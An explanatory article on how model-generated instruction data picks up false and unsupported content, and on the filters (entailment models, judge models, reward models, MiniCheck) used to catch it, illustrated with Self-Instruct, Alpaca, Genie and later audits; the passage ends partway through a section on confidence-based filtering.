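# Factual and faithfulness errors in model-generated instruction data, and filtering them out before training

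## Instruction data written by language models, and two kinds of error in it

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents. This stage, called pre-training, is the longest, and it produces a model that is good at continuing a text but rather poor at doing what somebody asks. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call such models "completion machines". Given the line "What is the capital of France?", one of them may carry on with more quiz questions. Developers close the gap with fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset. They use instruction data, examples that pair a request (the instruction, sometimes with an input text such as an article to summarise) with the answer that the model should learn to give. Training makes that answer more probable when the model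 receives that instruction. Nothing in this step tests whether the answer is right, so the model learns false answers in the same way as true ones.

Writing instruction data by hand is slow. Someone has to think of a task and know enough to solve it, and people tend to come up with the same popular tasks. For these reasons, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had the model GPT-3 write its own training examples in *Self-Instruct*, an early pipeline of this kind. Writing by hand is also expensive. In *Genie*, a method for generating examples from documents, Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) estimate that an expert annotator costs about $4.45 per question and a call to a model costs two to four cents. At the annotator's rate, their 300,000 examples would have cost more than a million dollars. Data written by people also contain biases and errors, as Long, Wang and colleagues (2024) point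 out in *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation*.

By 2026, language models routinely wrote instruction data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes synthetic data, meaning data generated by models, as having gone from a niche technique to a core component of training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, says that models wrote the fine-tuning answers for chat, mathematics, programming and safety, and that in many cases another company's model wrote them.

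### From seed to trained model

In most pipelines, developers choose a seed, a model writes an instruction from it, a model writes the answer, a filter removes some items, and the rest are used for fine-tuning.

The seed can be a few handwritten tasks, a collection of prompts typed by real users (NVIDIA's chat data start this way), or a document. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset built from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A document used as a seed is the item's source document, and a checker can compare the finished item with it. Some methods have no source document. *DS²-Instruct* (2026), which produces data for specialist fields, needs neither documents nor seed examples, so anyone checking its output has to find the facts elsewhere.

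The generator is the model that writes the instructions, the answers or both, and the trained model is the one that developers then fine-tune on the resulting data. They may be the same model, as in Self-Instruct, or unrelated models. There may also be several generators. SYNTH uses one small model to write the questions and another to write the answers, and the answering model receives the question, the passage it was based on and a closely related passage. In Genie, a single model writes the question and answer together from a prompt that contains four worked examples and a new passage. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, took human-written web text as the answer and had a model write an instruction to fit it. A falsehood in such an answer comes from whoever wrote the web page, but the generator can still make a mistake by writing an instruction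 that the text does not really answer.

A filter is a scoring rule with a threshold, and the yield is the share of generated items that pass. In Genie, every example must pass three filters. The format filter discards examples that have a missing part, are under ten words, or are much too long for their passage. The other two score faithfulness to the passage and general quality. In NVIDIA's chat pipeline, a model instead writes several answers to each prompt and a scoring model picks the best one. This improves the average answer, but if all the candidates contain the same false statement, the chosen answer does too.

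*Know What You Don't Know* (2026) describes the common pattern: developers generate a corpus, filter it and train on it, and the trained model's behavior has little influence on how the data is generated. So in most pipelines, filtering is the last step that can keep a bad example out of training.

### True of the world, or supported by the source

A statement is factual if it is true of the world. It is faithful if the source document supports it, whether or not the document is right. The distinction comes from research on automatic summarisation, where Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, needed it to sort out what summarising systems were adding to news articles. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts it too, defining faithfulness as "staying consistent and truthful to the provided source"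 and measuring factuality against world knowledge. ("Hallucination" is the field's loose word for both kinds of failure.)

The two properties vary independently. Suppose that a generator receives this invented passage:

> Kilimanjaro is a dormant volcano in Kenya. It has three volcanic cones and rises 5,895 metres above sea level.

The mountain is in Tanzania; the rest is correct. The instruction is "State one fact about Kilimanjaro", and four possible answers are:

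| Answer | Faithful? | Factual? | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilimanjaro rises 5,895 metres above sea level. | Yes | Yes | The passage, which is right on this point |
| Kilimanjaro is in Kenya. | Yes | No | The passage, which is wrong on this point |
| Kilimanjaro's highest cone is Kibo. | No | Yes | Outside the passage, and correct |
| Edmund Hillary made the first ascent of Kilimanjaro. | No | No | Outside the passage, and wrong |

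A check against the passage accepts the Kenya answer and rejects the Kibo answer, while a check against a good atlas does the reverse. Yehudai and colleagues write that a faithfulness check can stand in for a correctness check when the source data are trustworthy. That is mostly a safe assumption for an encyclopedia, but it may not be for an arbitrary web page.

An answer can also be true and contradict its source, as "Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania" would here. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage that contains the claim that water has a smell. "Water is odorless" would then count as a hallucination, even though it is common knowledge. Maynez and colleagues call true but unsupported content a "factual hallucination". They distinguish intrinsic errors, which distort the document's own material, from extrinsic errors, which add something new, and a factual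 hallucination can be either kind.

Whether the Kibo answer counts as an error in instruction data depends on what the trained model is for. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers about whether a summary must keep strictly to its document, and they accepted outside material if it was true. If the model will answer questions from documents that users supply, such as a company's contracts, the Kibo answer is an example of the wrong habit. If it will answer general questions without a document, the Kibo answer is harmless and the Kenya answer is the one to remove.

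The "Factual?" column oversimplifies. Huang and colleagues distinguish statements that contradict known facts from fabrications that nobody can verify. Their example of a fabrication is an answer blaming the Eiffel Tower's construction for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger". The animal never existed, so no reference work contradicts the claim, and a checker that searches for contradicting evidence will find none.

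### Other meanings of "faithful"

Papers define faithfulness differently. Long and colleagues list faithfulness and diversity as the two basic requirements for synthetic data, but they treat factual errors, incorrect labels and irrelevant content as failures of faithfulness, so their sense of the word is close to general correctness. For text, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the narrower sense in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, which is that the provided sources support the content. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two senses by defining faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", so whether the Kenya answer passes depends on which half of that definition one applies.

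Some papers use "faithfulness" to mean something else. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines a faithfulness hallucination as a response that fails to follow the user's instructions. *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models* (2023), a study of sarcasm detection, aims for synthetic data that resemble real data, and filters out whatever a classifier can recognise as synthetic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) counts these inconsistent definitions among the serious obstacles to benchmarking. They also make the literature harder to read, since two papers that both report a "faithfulness filter" may have removed quite different material.

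Faithful reasoning is a separate question. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines reasoning faithfulness as whether such an explanation accurately reflects the process behind the model's answer, and notes that researchers often confuse this with faithfulness to the input. A model can write a summary that its source supports line by line, yet give an account of its reasoning that has little to do with how it produced the summary.

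### Instructions that go wrong

Errors can come from the instruction as well as the answer. The question "In which year did Edmund Hillary make the first ascent of Kilimanjaro?" has no correct year as its answer, because Hillary did not make that ascent. The question "How many people climb Kilimanjaro each year?" is reasonable, but the passage above contains no figure, so any number in the answer would be unfaithful even if it were correct.

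An error is harder to catch when the generator copies it from the source into the question, as in "Which Kenyan mountain rises 5,895 metres above sea level?" The answer, "Kilimanjaro", is not false on its own, so a filter that examines only answers will miss the error, which is the word "Kenyan". Genie's automatic filters do not assess the question directly either, though its human reviewers separately rated whether each question was clear and whether it was relevant to the content.

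A faulty instruction can still make a sound training example if the answer addresses the fault, for example by correcting the premise about Hillary or stating that the passage gives no figure for climbers. SYNTH includes such pairs on purpose. About 20% of its questions are negative, absurd or ambiguous, and their target answers are corrections, hedges or refusals (answers in which the model declines to help or admits that it does not know). According to *It's All Training*, the reason is that a dataset in which every question has a confident answer teaches the model always to answer. A filter that removed every defective question would also remove these examples.

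### Claims, and the models that check them

Long answers are often right in some places and wrong in others, so many checking methods split an answer into atomic claims, short statements of a single fact each. "Kilimanjaro, a dormant volcano in Kenya, rises 5,895 metres above sea level, and its highest cone is Kibo" contains four claims: that Kilimanjaro is a dormant volcano, that it is in Kenya, that it rises 5,895 metres above sea level and that its highest cone is Kibo. One of these is false and a different one is unfaithful, which a single verdict on the whole sentence would hide. One method that Wang and colleagues review splits the answer into claims, finds evidence for each, tests whether the evidence supports it and combines the verdicts.

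For the test of support, the standard tool is an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. With the Kilimanjaro passage as premise, a correct classifier finds that "Kilimanjaro is in Kenya" follows, "Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania" contradicts and the Kibo claim does neither. The model's task is the relation between the two texts; the truth of the premise does not come into it. To score an entire answer, Zhang and colleagues describe an average over its sentences:

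$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le j \le m} p_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences in the answer, $m$ is the number of pieces of evidence, and $p_{ij}$ is the entailment model's probability that sentence $i$ follows from piece of evidence $j$. Each sentence's score is its highest $p_{ij}$ across all the evidence. An answer with one well-supported sentence at 0.9 and one invented sentence at 0.1 scores 0.5, so the threshold determines whether the invented sentence enters the training data.

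A judge model is a language model that developers prompt to grade or verify an item. It is more flexible than an entailment model because its prompt can set any criteria and include the source document, a rubric or web search results. Without any of these, it has only what it learned in training. The criteria matter as much as the choice of judge. NVIDIA's team used a judge model to filter science data for format compliance and reasoning quality, but an answer can do well on both and still get a fact wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that relying heavily on language models to score and filter data introduces biases specific to the scoring model.

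To build a reward model, developers have people compare answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, then train a model to give higher scores to the kind of answer people liked. The model gives each answer a single score for how good it looks. Genie discards examples that score below 0.5, and NVIDIA's chat pipeline uses a reward model to choose among candidate answers. The score reflects qualities like relevance and clarity that are hard to measure separately, but it is a weak measure of truth. "Edmund Hillary made the first ascent of Kilimanjaro" is a clear, direct reply to the instruction, and a reward model that hasn't learned who climbed the mountain is unlikely to give it a lower score for being false.

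## How false and unsupported content gets into the data

Wang and colleagues published Self-Instruct's prompts, its filters, and some of the incorrect items it generated, so readers can see fairly clearly where errors enter the pipeline and why nothing stops them.

### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Self-Instruct started from 175 tasks that the team and their labmates wrote by hand, each an instruction with one worked example. To get new instructions, the pipeline drew eight from the pool (six handwritten, two that GPT-3 had written earlier) and listed them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". GPT-3 continued the list from Task 9. The pipeline then prompted GPT-3 again to decide whether each new instruction was a classification task, one with a small set of possible answers, such as labelling a review positive or negative.

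For tasks other than classification, GPT-3 then wrote an input, if the task needed one, followed by the output. For classification tasks, it wrote the label first and then an input to match. Wang and colleagues reversed the order because inputs written first tended to favor one label. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences that had none. The reversal also means that if GPT-3 starts with the label "ungrammatical" and then writes a grammatical sentence, the mistake is in the input.

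In either order, GPT-3 made up the material as well as the answer. The finished dataset has 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, and 46,561 of those examples include an input that GPT-3 wrote. The filters worked as follows:

- A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order.
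- The pipeline dropped instructions containing words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", since GPT-3 could only handle text.
- It dropped exact duplicates, and also examples that had the same instruction and input but different outputs.
- Simple rules removed instructions that were too long or too short, and outputs that just repeated the input.

None of these rules tests whether an answer is true. The false claim that Edmund Hillary made the first ascent of Kilimanjaro would pass them all. The rule about differing outputs comes closest, because two conflicting answers to one question usually can't both be right. But it only works when the generator gives conflicting answers to the same input, so a false statement that appears only once would pass.

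One author then checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one example for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input was suitable in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three parts were valid in only 54%. From sampling error alone, the true share of acceptable outputs could be anywhere from about 51% to 65%, and a second reader might have judged some examples differently.

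The other 42% includes responses that are useless but not false. For example, GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python that return a stored salary. The check was also lenient in places. Wang and colleagues list as fully valid an explanation of how to tie shoelaces that tells the beginner to wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the loose end, which would not tie the shoe properly.

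Wang and colleagues considered this noise acceptable because most of the faulty items were in the right format or partly correct and could still teach a model to follow instructions. That was reasonable for GPT-3, which mostly answered instructions with irrelevant or repetitive text before fine-tuning and could learn something about how to respond even from a flawed example. The argument is weaker for a model that already follows instructions and whose users care about factual accuracy.

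A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used the same 175 seed tasks with a simpler pipeline and a stronger generator, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They generated 52,000 items for less than $500 and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, the resulting model beat text-davinci-003 in 90 cases and lost in 89. This near tie is weak evidence of accuracy, because they also report that their model hallucinated often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974. The trained model's error could have come from LLaMA's pre-training, so it does not prove that the instruction data contained the same mistake.

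A cleaned version of the data, alpaca-cleaned, came out later. The *alpaca_cleaned_dataset* function in torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, loads it by default. Anyone comparing two models "trained on Alpaca" therefore needs to check which version each used.

### Why generators write things that are wrong

Often the generator lacks a fact and writes something plausible instead. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, built and later audited a dataset of 2,676 conversations about studying abroad, which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro generated in 2024. One answer says that international students who have lived in Australia for more than 12 months may be eligible for Medicare, the public health scheme. They generally are not eligible, and their visas require them to hold private cover. Another answer says "Commonwealth Scholarships" are open to students from several countries,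 including Brazil, which is not a member of the Commonwealth. These errors are hard to spot because Medicare and the Commonwealth are both real and the sentences read like ordinary advice. Hosen found that the most common fault was invented detail of this kind, including minimum test scores, entry requirements and statistics credited to real organisations.

The prompt probably made this worse. It told Gemini to act as an experienced advisor and to write a structured answer with headings and a final list of "Action Steps". That format requires specifics, and the prompt did not say that Gemini could answer that no such scholarship is known. A follow-up prompt gave Gemini a summary of its previous answer and asked it to build on that, so a scholarship invented in the first reply could easily reappear in the second and third.

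Templates cause a different problem, because they can produce questions that have no true answer. Hosen's pipeline filled its templates with random values, drawn from at least 30 countries, five degree levels and five sources of funding. A template with all three slots can produce at least 750 questions, and no step checked whether the combinations made sense. One question was about the MS in Data Science at Harvard Medical School, which has no such programme, and Gemini made up the entry requirements. Questions about a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford are a milder case, since Oxford does teach medicine but calls its degree the BM BCh. A better-informed generator would help with such questions only if it also rejected their false premises. The obvious fix is to fill the templates from a list of real degree programmes instead of combining values at random.

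Some instructions make sense but depend on material that the generator doesn't have. GPT-3 produced this one for Self-Instruct: "Find out what the author's attitude towards working part-time is." There was no author or text, so GPT-3 wrote a short paragraph about the advantages and difficulties of part-time work, then concluded that the author "seems to be positive" about it. Wang and colleagues marked the input as faulty but the output as acceptable, presumably because the conclusion fits the paragraph. But the item also gives a model an example of making up a missing document. For a model that will answer questions about users' own files, this may be worse than an ordinary wrong fact.

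A second Self-Instruct item asks which of several job candidates has the highest salary. The input is six rows of consecutive numbers, none of which is a salary, and the output is "Highest salary". The keyword filter was meant to remove requests that GPT-3 could not carry out, but it matches only a few words for visual material, and neither of these instructions contains one. Discarding all 35,878 examples without an input would also have removed many good ones, since an instruction like "write an essay about school safety" needs no input.

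Language models also make calculation errors because they predict digits and comparison signs the same way they predict words, and no step performs the calculation unless the pipeline adds a calculator or runs the code. One Self-Instruct item asks for a function that returns a given number of words from a list. GPT-3's code stops one word early, so a request for five returns four. Someone reading the code quickly could easily miss the error, but running it once would reveal it.

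Running code does not catch every error, however. *X-Coder* (2026) generates competitive programming tasks with solutions and tests, and includes a human audit of 150 tasks. The reference solution and the expected test results were wrong in 12.7% of them, even though the pipeline had verified both. 94% of the errors came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying how the program should read its input and print its output, which left the tests with empty expected results. The pipeline chose expected results by a vote among candidate solutions, and a bare function prints nothing when it runs, so presumably the candidates all gave empty output and the vote accepted it. The project added a rule to reject such tasks before building its final training set, so 12.7% probably overstates the errors that reached the trained model.

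Even when a generator is given the right document, it may add to it or distort it. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a fairly small model (3 billion parameters) that learned to write a new document from a related one. It writes pre-training text, not instruction data, but the failure is the same. One source document is a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego. Its writer considers Caffe Calabria by far the best and complains that Café Lestat buys the same beans but has average baristas who can't make a proper espresso. In the generated version, Café Lestat is "by far" the stand-out and its baristas are "amazing". The generated version also puts the number of coffee shops in the city at just under 100, with almost half of them on one avenue.

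The praise for Café Lestat reverses the source, which makes it an intrinsic error in Maynez and colleagues' terms. The number of coffee shops is extrinsic. It could be true, but a checker couldn't tell from the post. The model had no instructions about how closely to follow its source, so the method allows some of these departures from the source by design.

A prompt can tell the generator to use only the source and also ask for details the source doesn't contain. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, generated medical exam questions from clinical guidelines. They told the generator to work "STRICTLY" from the guideline and leave out outside information. The same prompt asked for realistic patients, with ages, symptoms, a clear timeline and travel history, and for plausible wrong options. A guideline on treating malaria, for example, contains no individual patient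 with a travel history, so the generator has to invent one. The invented details are harmless as long as they don't affect the diagnosis, but that is hard to guarantee in a question about diagnosis.

People also introduce mistakes. Self-Instruct prompted GPT-3 with the same handwritten demonstrations each time it generated a non-classification example. One demonstration asks for all the country names in a paragraph about a James Bond novel, and its handwritten answer includes "English", "German" and "Chinese", which are not country names. The error is small and may have had no effect, but it was in every one of those prompts.

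### How common the errors are

Self-Instruct's 58% figure describes data that GPT-3 wrote in 2022 and is not a sound estimate for data written by a current model. Later audits generally report lower error rates, but their subjects and methods differ too much to establish a trend.

Hosen's dataset also comes from a model that was weak by current standards. Hosen drew 40 training answers at random and had a single judge model, from a different company than the generator, look for false statements. Each disputed claim had to be checked against an outside source, such as a government or university page. By a strict count, 11 of the 40 answers (27.5%) contained at least one clear error. A looser count, including less certain errors such as a wrong accreditation body, gave 16 (40%). The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 16% to 43% for the strict count and 26% to 55% for the looser one. No person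 confirmed the judge's verdicts, and Hosen calls the rates indicative.

The conversations contain about 2.6 answers each, so the error rate per conversation must be higher than the rate per answer. If the strict rate is right and errors are independent, a little over half of the conversations contain at least one clear error. The share is lower if errors cluster in certain conversations, which may well happen when each answer builds on the last.

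All of this data had passed five validation scripts. They checked the format, looked for duplicates and repeated answers, measured the balance of topics and confirmed that the text was ready for training. Every record had the right structure, and the scripts found no duplicate conversations. Like Self-Instruct's filters, the scripts did not check whether the advice was correct.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* uses a much larger sample and, unusually, compares generated text with real text. A judge model sorted 10,000 documents from each of three collections, one real and two generated. It put documents that were mostly opinion or about private people in a separate category because nobody could check them. The generated collections come from models trained on 10 billion and 50 billion tokens of real text (a token is a word or part of one). The last column below is calculated from the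 other figures and excludes the uncheckable documents.

| Collection | Not checkable | No factual error | Factual error | Errors among checkable documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% | 2.6% |
| Generated, 10 billion tokens | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% | 23.0% |
| Generated, 50 billion tokens | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% | 12.7% |

The judge received each document with a short prompt and no reference material, so the absolute error rates may be unreliable. The comparison is more reliable because the same judge scored all three collections. Documents with errors were roughly five to eight times as common in generated text as in real text. The rate fell by over 40% when the generator had more text to learn from, even without a fact-checking filter. This is consistent with the idea that many errors come from gaps in what the generator had learned.

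The mistakes the judge listed are mostly small and specific. One football article says Chelsea is about to sell Cesc Fàbregas to Arsenal, the club he had actually left for Barcelona in 2011. An article about glue places the German company UHU in the Netherlands. A reader who wasn't looking for these mistakes wouldn't notice them. The percentages don't apply directly to instruction data, though, because these generators are far smaller than the models that usually write it, and their task was to imitate web pages.

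There is less evidence on stronger generators. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to generate their medical data. One clinician audited 60 items from an early version of the dataset and rejected 10. Six items (10%, confidence interval 5% to 20%) contained a factual error, four contained a hallucination and four contained an unsafe recommendation. The most common problem was an ambiguous question, which the clinician found in ten items. The team then changed the pipeline to prevent these faults, so the figures do not describe the final dataset.

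For the later version, they had two judge models screen about 200 items from each of its four parts. The same generator wrote all the answers, but the questions came from different places. The table gives the share of items each judge flagged for a factual error.

| Origin of the questions | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing public medical questions | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| New questions modelled on the public ones | 9.5% | 6.5% |
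| New questions written from clinical guidelines | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| New patient cases modelled on clinicians' cases | 26.0% | 8.0% |

On the patient cases, one judge flagged more than three times as many errors as the other, so a dataset's measured error rate can depend heavily on which model judges it. On the clinician's 60 items, each judge found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations. Both judges rated the questions written from guidelines worse than the public ones. Starting from an authoritative source evidently did not keep errors out, though some of the flagged errors will be false alarms.

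Whether medical advice is an error can depend on where the patient lives. The original prompts instructed the generator to avoid outdated treatments. Four clinicians who reviewed the prompts for Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues objected that this could backfire in places with few resources, where an older treatment may be the one available.

The same project also checked for errors without an outside judge. After gpt-oss-120b had written 180,725 multiple-choice questions and marked the correct option for each, it tried to answer every question eight times. On 7.7% of them it never chose the option it had marked, and the team dropped these questions. On 6.3% of all the questions, every recorded attempt gave the same other option, so either the marked answer was wrong, the attempts were wrong or the question was unclear. Not all the dropped questions were the generator's mistakes, since the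 model missed slightly more often (8.4%) on public questions with answers marked by people, and an attempt that was cut off before finishing also counted as a miss. More worryingly, the check can leave errors in the data. If the model has learned something false, it can mark the wrong option and then choose it again, so the question is kept.

Better generators still produce items that lack the material needed to answer them. In the set modelled on public questions, 16,131 of the roughly 215,000 new items were multiple-choice questions with no options. A simple script can find those, but not an item that refers to a missing article about part-time work.

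*QUEST* (2026), a project that trains research agents on synthetic tasks, reports fewer faults in its final fine-tuning data. Its annotators examined 100 tasks with definite answers and recorded five failures, counting one issue twice under different headings. All were mismatches between a task and its grading. For example, one question left out a condition that its grading rubric required, and two automatic graders imposed conditions that the rubric did not contain. An earlier filtering step had already removed many poor examples, and the audit did not check every fact in the answers. In a separate comparison of 110 automatic grading decisions with human ones, the graders made two mistakes, both times accepting a wrong answer. Audits like this are slow because a single example can contain more than 100 grading criteria and 2,000 lines of code, and can take over an hour to inspect.

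## Checking an answer against the document it was written from

A generator may add claims that aren't in its source document, as the post about coffeehouses showed. *It's All Training* mentions that the same can happen with EntiGraph, a method that writes new text about how the people, places and ideas in a document relate to one another. If no later step verifies the text, the added claims end up in the training data. But a checker can test the finished answer against the document, so it doesn't need a search engine or an expert.

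The usual check treats the document as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. An entailment model estimates the probability $p(D, a)$ that answer $a$ follows from document $D$, and the filter keeps the answer only if

$$p(D, a) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the developers choose. A stricter version splits the answer into atomic claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and keeps it only if the lowest-scoring claim passes:

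$$\min_{1 \le i \le n} p(D, c_i) \ge \tau$$

Take the Kilimanjaro passage again, which gives the mountain's height and says that it has three cones but doesn't name them. Suppose the answer is "Kilimanjaro is a dormant volcano that rises 5,895 metres above sea level, and its highest cone is Kibo." An entailment model might score the three claims at 0.98 (dormant volcano), 0.97 (height) and 0.04 (Kibo), and the answer as a whole at 0.60. These scores are invented, but they show how the choice of rule can decide the outcome at a threshold of 0.5:

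| Rule | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.60 | Keep |
| Average of the claims | 0.66 | Keep |
| Lowest-scoring claim | 0.04 | Discard |

A perfect entailment model would also give the whole answer a low score, because a passage that supports only two of its three claims does not support the whole answer. Real models are less reliable, and Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) argue in *MiniCheck* that earlier specialised checkers often fail to account for every fact in a sentence.

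When an answer is checked claim by claim, the checker's mistakes add up. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and these mistakes are independent, the strict rule of discarding any answer with a rejected claim removes 14% of fully faithful answers with three claims and 40% of those with ten. The filter therefore favors short answers over equally faithful long ones.

### Genie

Genie applies the whole-answer rule. Yehudai and colleagues crawled Wikipedia, removed headers, footers and sidebars, and converted each page to Markdown, a plain-text format that preserves headings, lists and tables. They then used the table of contents to split each page into passages. For some datasets, they instead used passages that annotators had already selected for Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries.

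The prompt included an instruction to add nothing that wasn't in the document. The generator output the most probable token at each step, which tends to keep answers closer to the source. The main generator was Falcon-40B, which had only been pre-trained, and Llama-2-70B produced a second version of the data.

Three filters followed. The format filter allowed answers up to 1.5 times as long as their passage and summaries up to a quarter as long. The faithfulness filter used an 11-billion-parameter entailment model built on Google's T5, with the passage as premise and the generated example as hypothesis. The last filter was the reward model, with its cut-off of 0.5.

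Annotators reviewed 100 unfiltered and 100 filtered examples from the crawled pages to assess the filters. The last column gives results for examples from the cleaner Natural Questions passages.

| Reviewers' judgement | Crawled pages, unfiltered | Crawled pages, filtered | Natural Questions passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question relevant to the passage | 67% | 92% | 98% |
| Question clear | 63% | 67% | 91% |
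| Answer addresses the question | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Answer faithful to the passage | 53% | 76% | 88% |
| Overall quality of the answer (out of 5) | 3.48 | 4.58 | 4.74 |

Faithfulness rose by 23 percentage points. The two samples contained different items, and from sampling error alone the true increase could be anywhere from about 10 to 36 points. Nobody reviewed the entailment filter's output separately, so the improvement can only be credited to all three filters together. Even after filtering, almost a quarter of the answers were unfaithful. Starting from cleaner passages seems to have added another 12 points, about half as much as the filters did.

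The rise in relevant questions is more surprising because none of the filters scores the question by itself. Yehudai and colleagues think the entailment and reward scores carry an indirect signal about the question. That makes sense, because a question that has little to do with the passage is hard to answer faithfully from it. The scores carry almost no signal about clarity, which barely improved on the crawled pages.

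In interviews, the annotators said that the remaining unfaithful answers were often only subtly wrong. In some of them, the generator had added a true fact that was missing from the document, as in the earlier Kibo example. These answers wouldn't harm a model that will answer general questions, so for such a model the share of harmful answers is lower than 24%.

Yehudai and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples from each of several datasets. They compared Genie's data with two datasets of human answers: ASQA, which has carefully written answers to ambiguous questions, and ELI5, which comes from a Reddit forum. The table shows how faithful the answers from one of these models, Flan-xl, were on each dataset's test questions. "Entailment" is an entailment model's score, and "overlap" measures how much of the answer's wording comes from the passage.

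| Fine-tuned on | ASQA test: entailment | ASQA test: overlap | ELI5 test: entailment | ELI5 test: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 88.7 | 98.2 | 84.9 | 89.2 |
| ASQA (human answers) | 55.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 52.2 |
| ELI5 (human answers) | 33.5 | 52.9 | 5.6 | 29.0 |
| Genie, crawled pages | 74.9 | 77.9 | 37.9 | 58.5 |
| Genie, Natural Questions passages | 75.5 | 79.3 | 43.3 | 60.4 |

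Genie's data produced more faithful models than the human data on every measure here, but this is weaker evidence for the filter than it looks. The entailment score comes from the same metric that Yehudai and colleagues used for filtering, so the test would miss the same errors as the filter. The overlap score doesn't have this problem, and it gives the same result. The human datasets were also at a disadvantage, because their creators attached the documents after people had written the answers. In ELI5, the documents contain enough information to answer only 65% of the questions. Finally, the comparison doesn't include a model trained on unfiltered Genie data, so it can't separate the effect of the filters from the effect of generating answers from a document.

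The first row of the table shows that a high faithfulness score does not guarantee a good answer. Flan-xl was most faithful without further training because its answers were short and almost copied from the passage. Those answers scored poorly on the usual measure, ROUGE-L similarity to human reference answers. On ASQA they scored 10.5, compared with 28.2 after training on Genie's Natural Questions data and 31.4 after training on ASQA itself.

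The advantage was smaller with a larger model, Llama-2-13b-chat, which scored 76.2 on entailment for ASQA questions after training on Genie's data and 73.1 after training on ASQA. In a medical test, Flan-xl scored higher on entailment when trained on data from medical papers than on data from Wikipedia (81.8 against 73.1), but lower on overlap (78.2 against 84.2).

### MiniCheck, a smaller checker

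Checking millions of claims is slow with an 11-billion-parameter model and expensive with a large commercial one. Tang and colleagues built MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, for this job. It takes a document and a sentence, returns a score between 0 and 1, and by default counts the sentence as supported if the score is above 0.5.

Most of the work went into its training data. Tang and colleagues wanted examples in which a checker has to combine several sentences, and they made them as follows:

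1. They started from a real claim and split it into atomic claims. One example says that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000.
2. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and the other that a renovation doubled this.
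3. GPT-4 wrote a document containing all the sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 wrote further documents, each with one sentence left out. A document that doesn't mention the renovation no longer supports the capacity of 3,000, although it looks much like the first.

A second method started from real news articles and removed sentences from them. Together the two methods gave 14,000 examples, and the team added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. Three of the authors checked 80 examples and settled their disagreements. They found that the automatic labels were right for 80% of the examples from the first method and 78% of those from the second.

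The resulting model was still a good checker for its size. Across ten datasets with human labels, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on supported and unsupported claims) was 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking the 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model, apparently the one used in Genie's filter, reached only 61.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

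Tang and colleagues also tested splitting each sentence into atomic claims and requiring all of them to pass. This made little difference to GPT-4 (up 0.3 points) and made MiniCheck slightly worse (down 1.4 points), while multiplying the cost by two to four. They advise against splitting unless it clearly improves accuracy. Their advice applies to single sentences, but an answer in instruction data may run to several paragraphs, and checking it one sentence at a time is already a form of splitting. Splitting further can also show which part of a sentence is wrong, which a single score does not reveal. A later checker, *FaithLens* (2025), instead writes an explanation along with its verdict.

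### Confidence with and without the document

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ScIRGen*, check support without an entailment model. They generated 61,376 questions and answers about geoscience datasets, using the datasets' descriptions and related papers as sources. Their filter asks how much more probable an answer becomes once a language model has read the source:

$$\Delta = P(a \mid q, d) - P(a \mid q)$$

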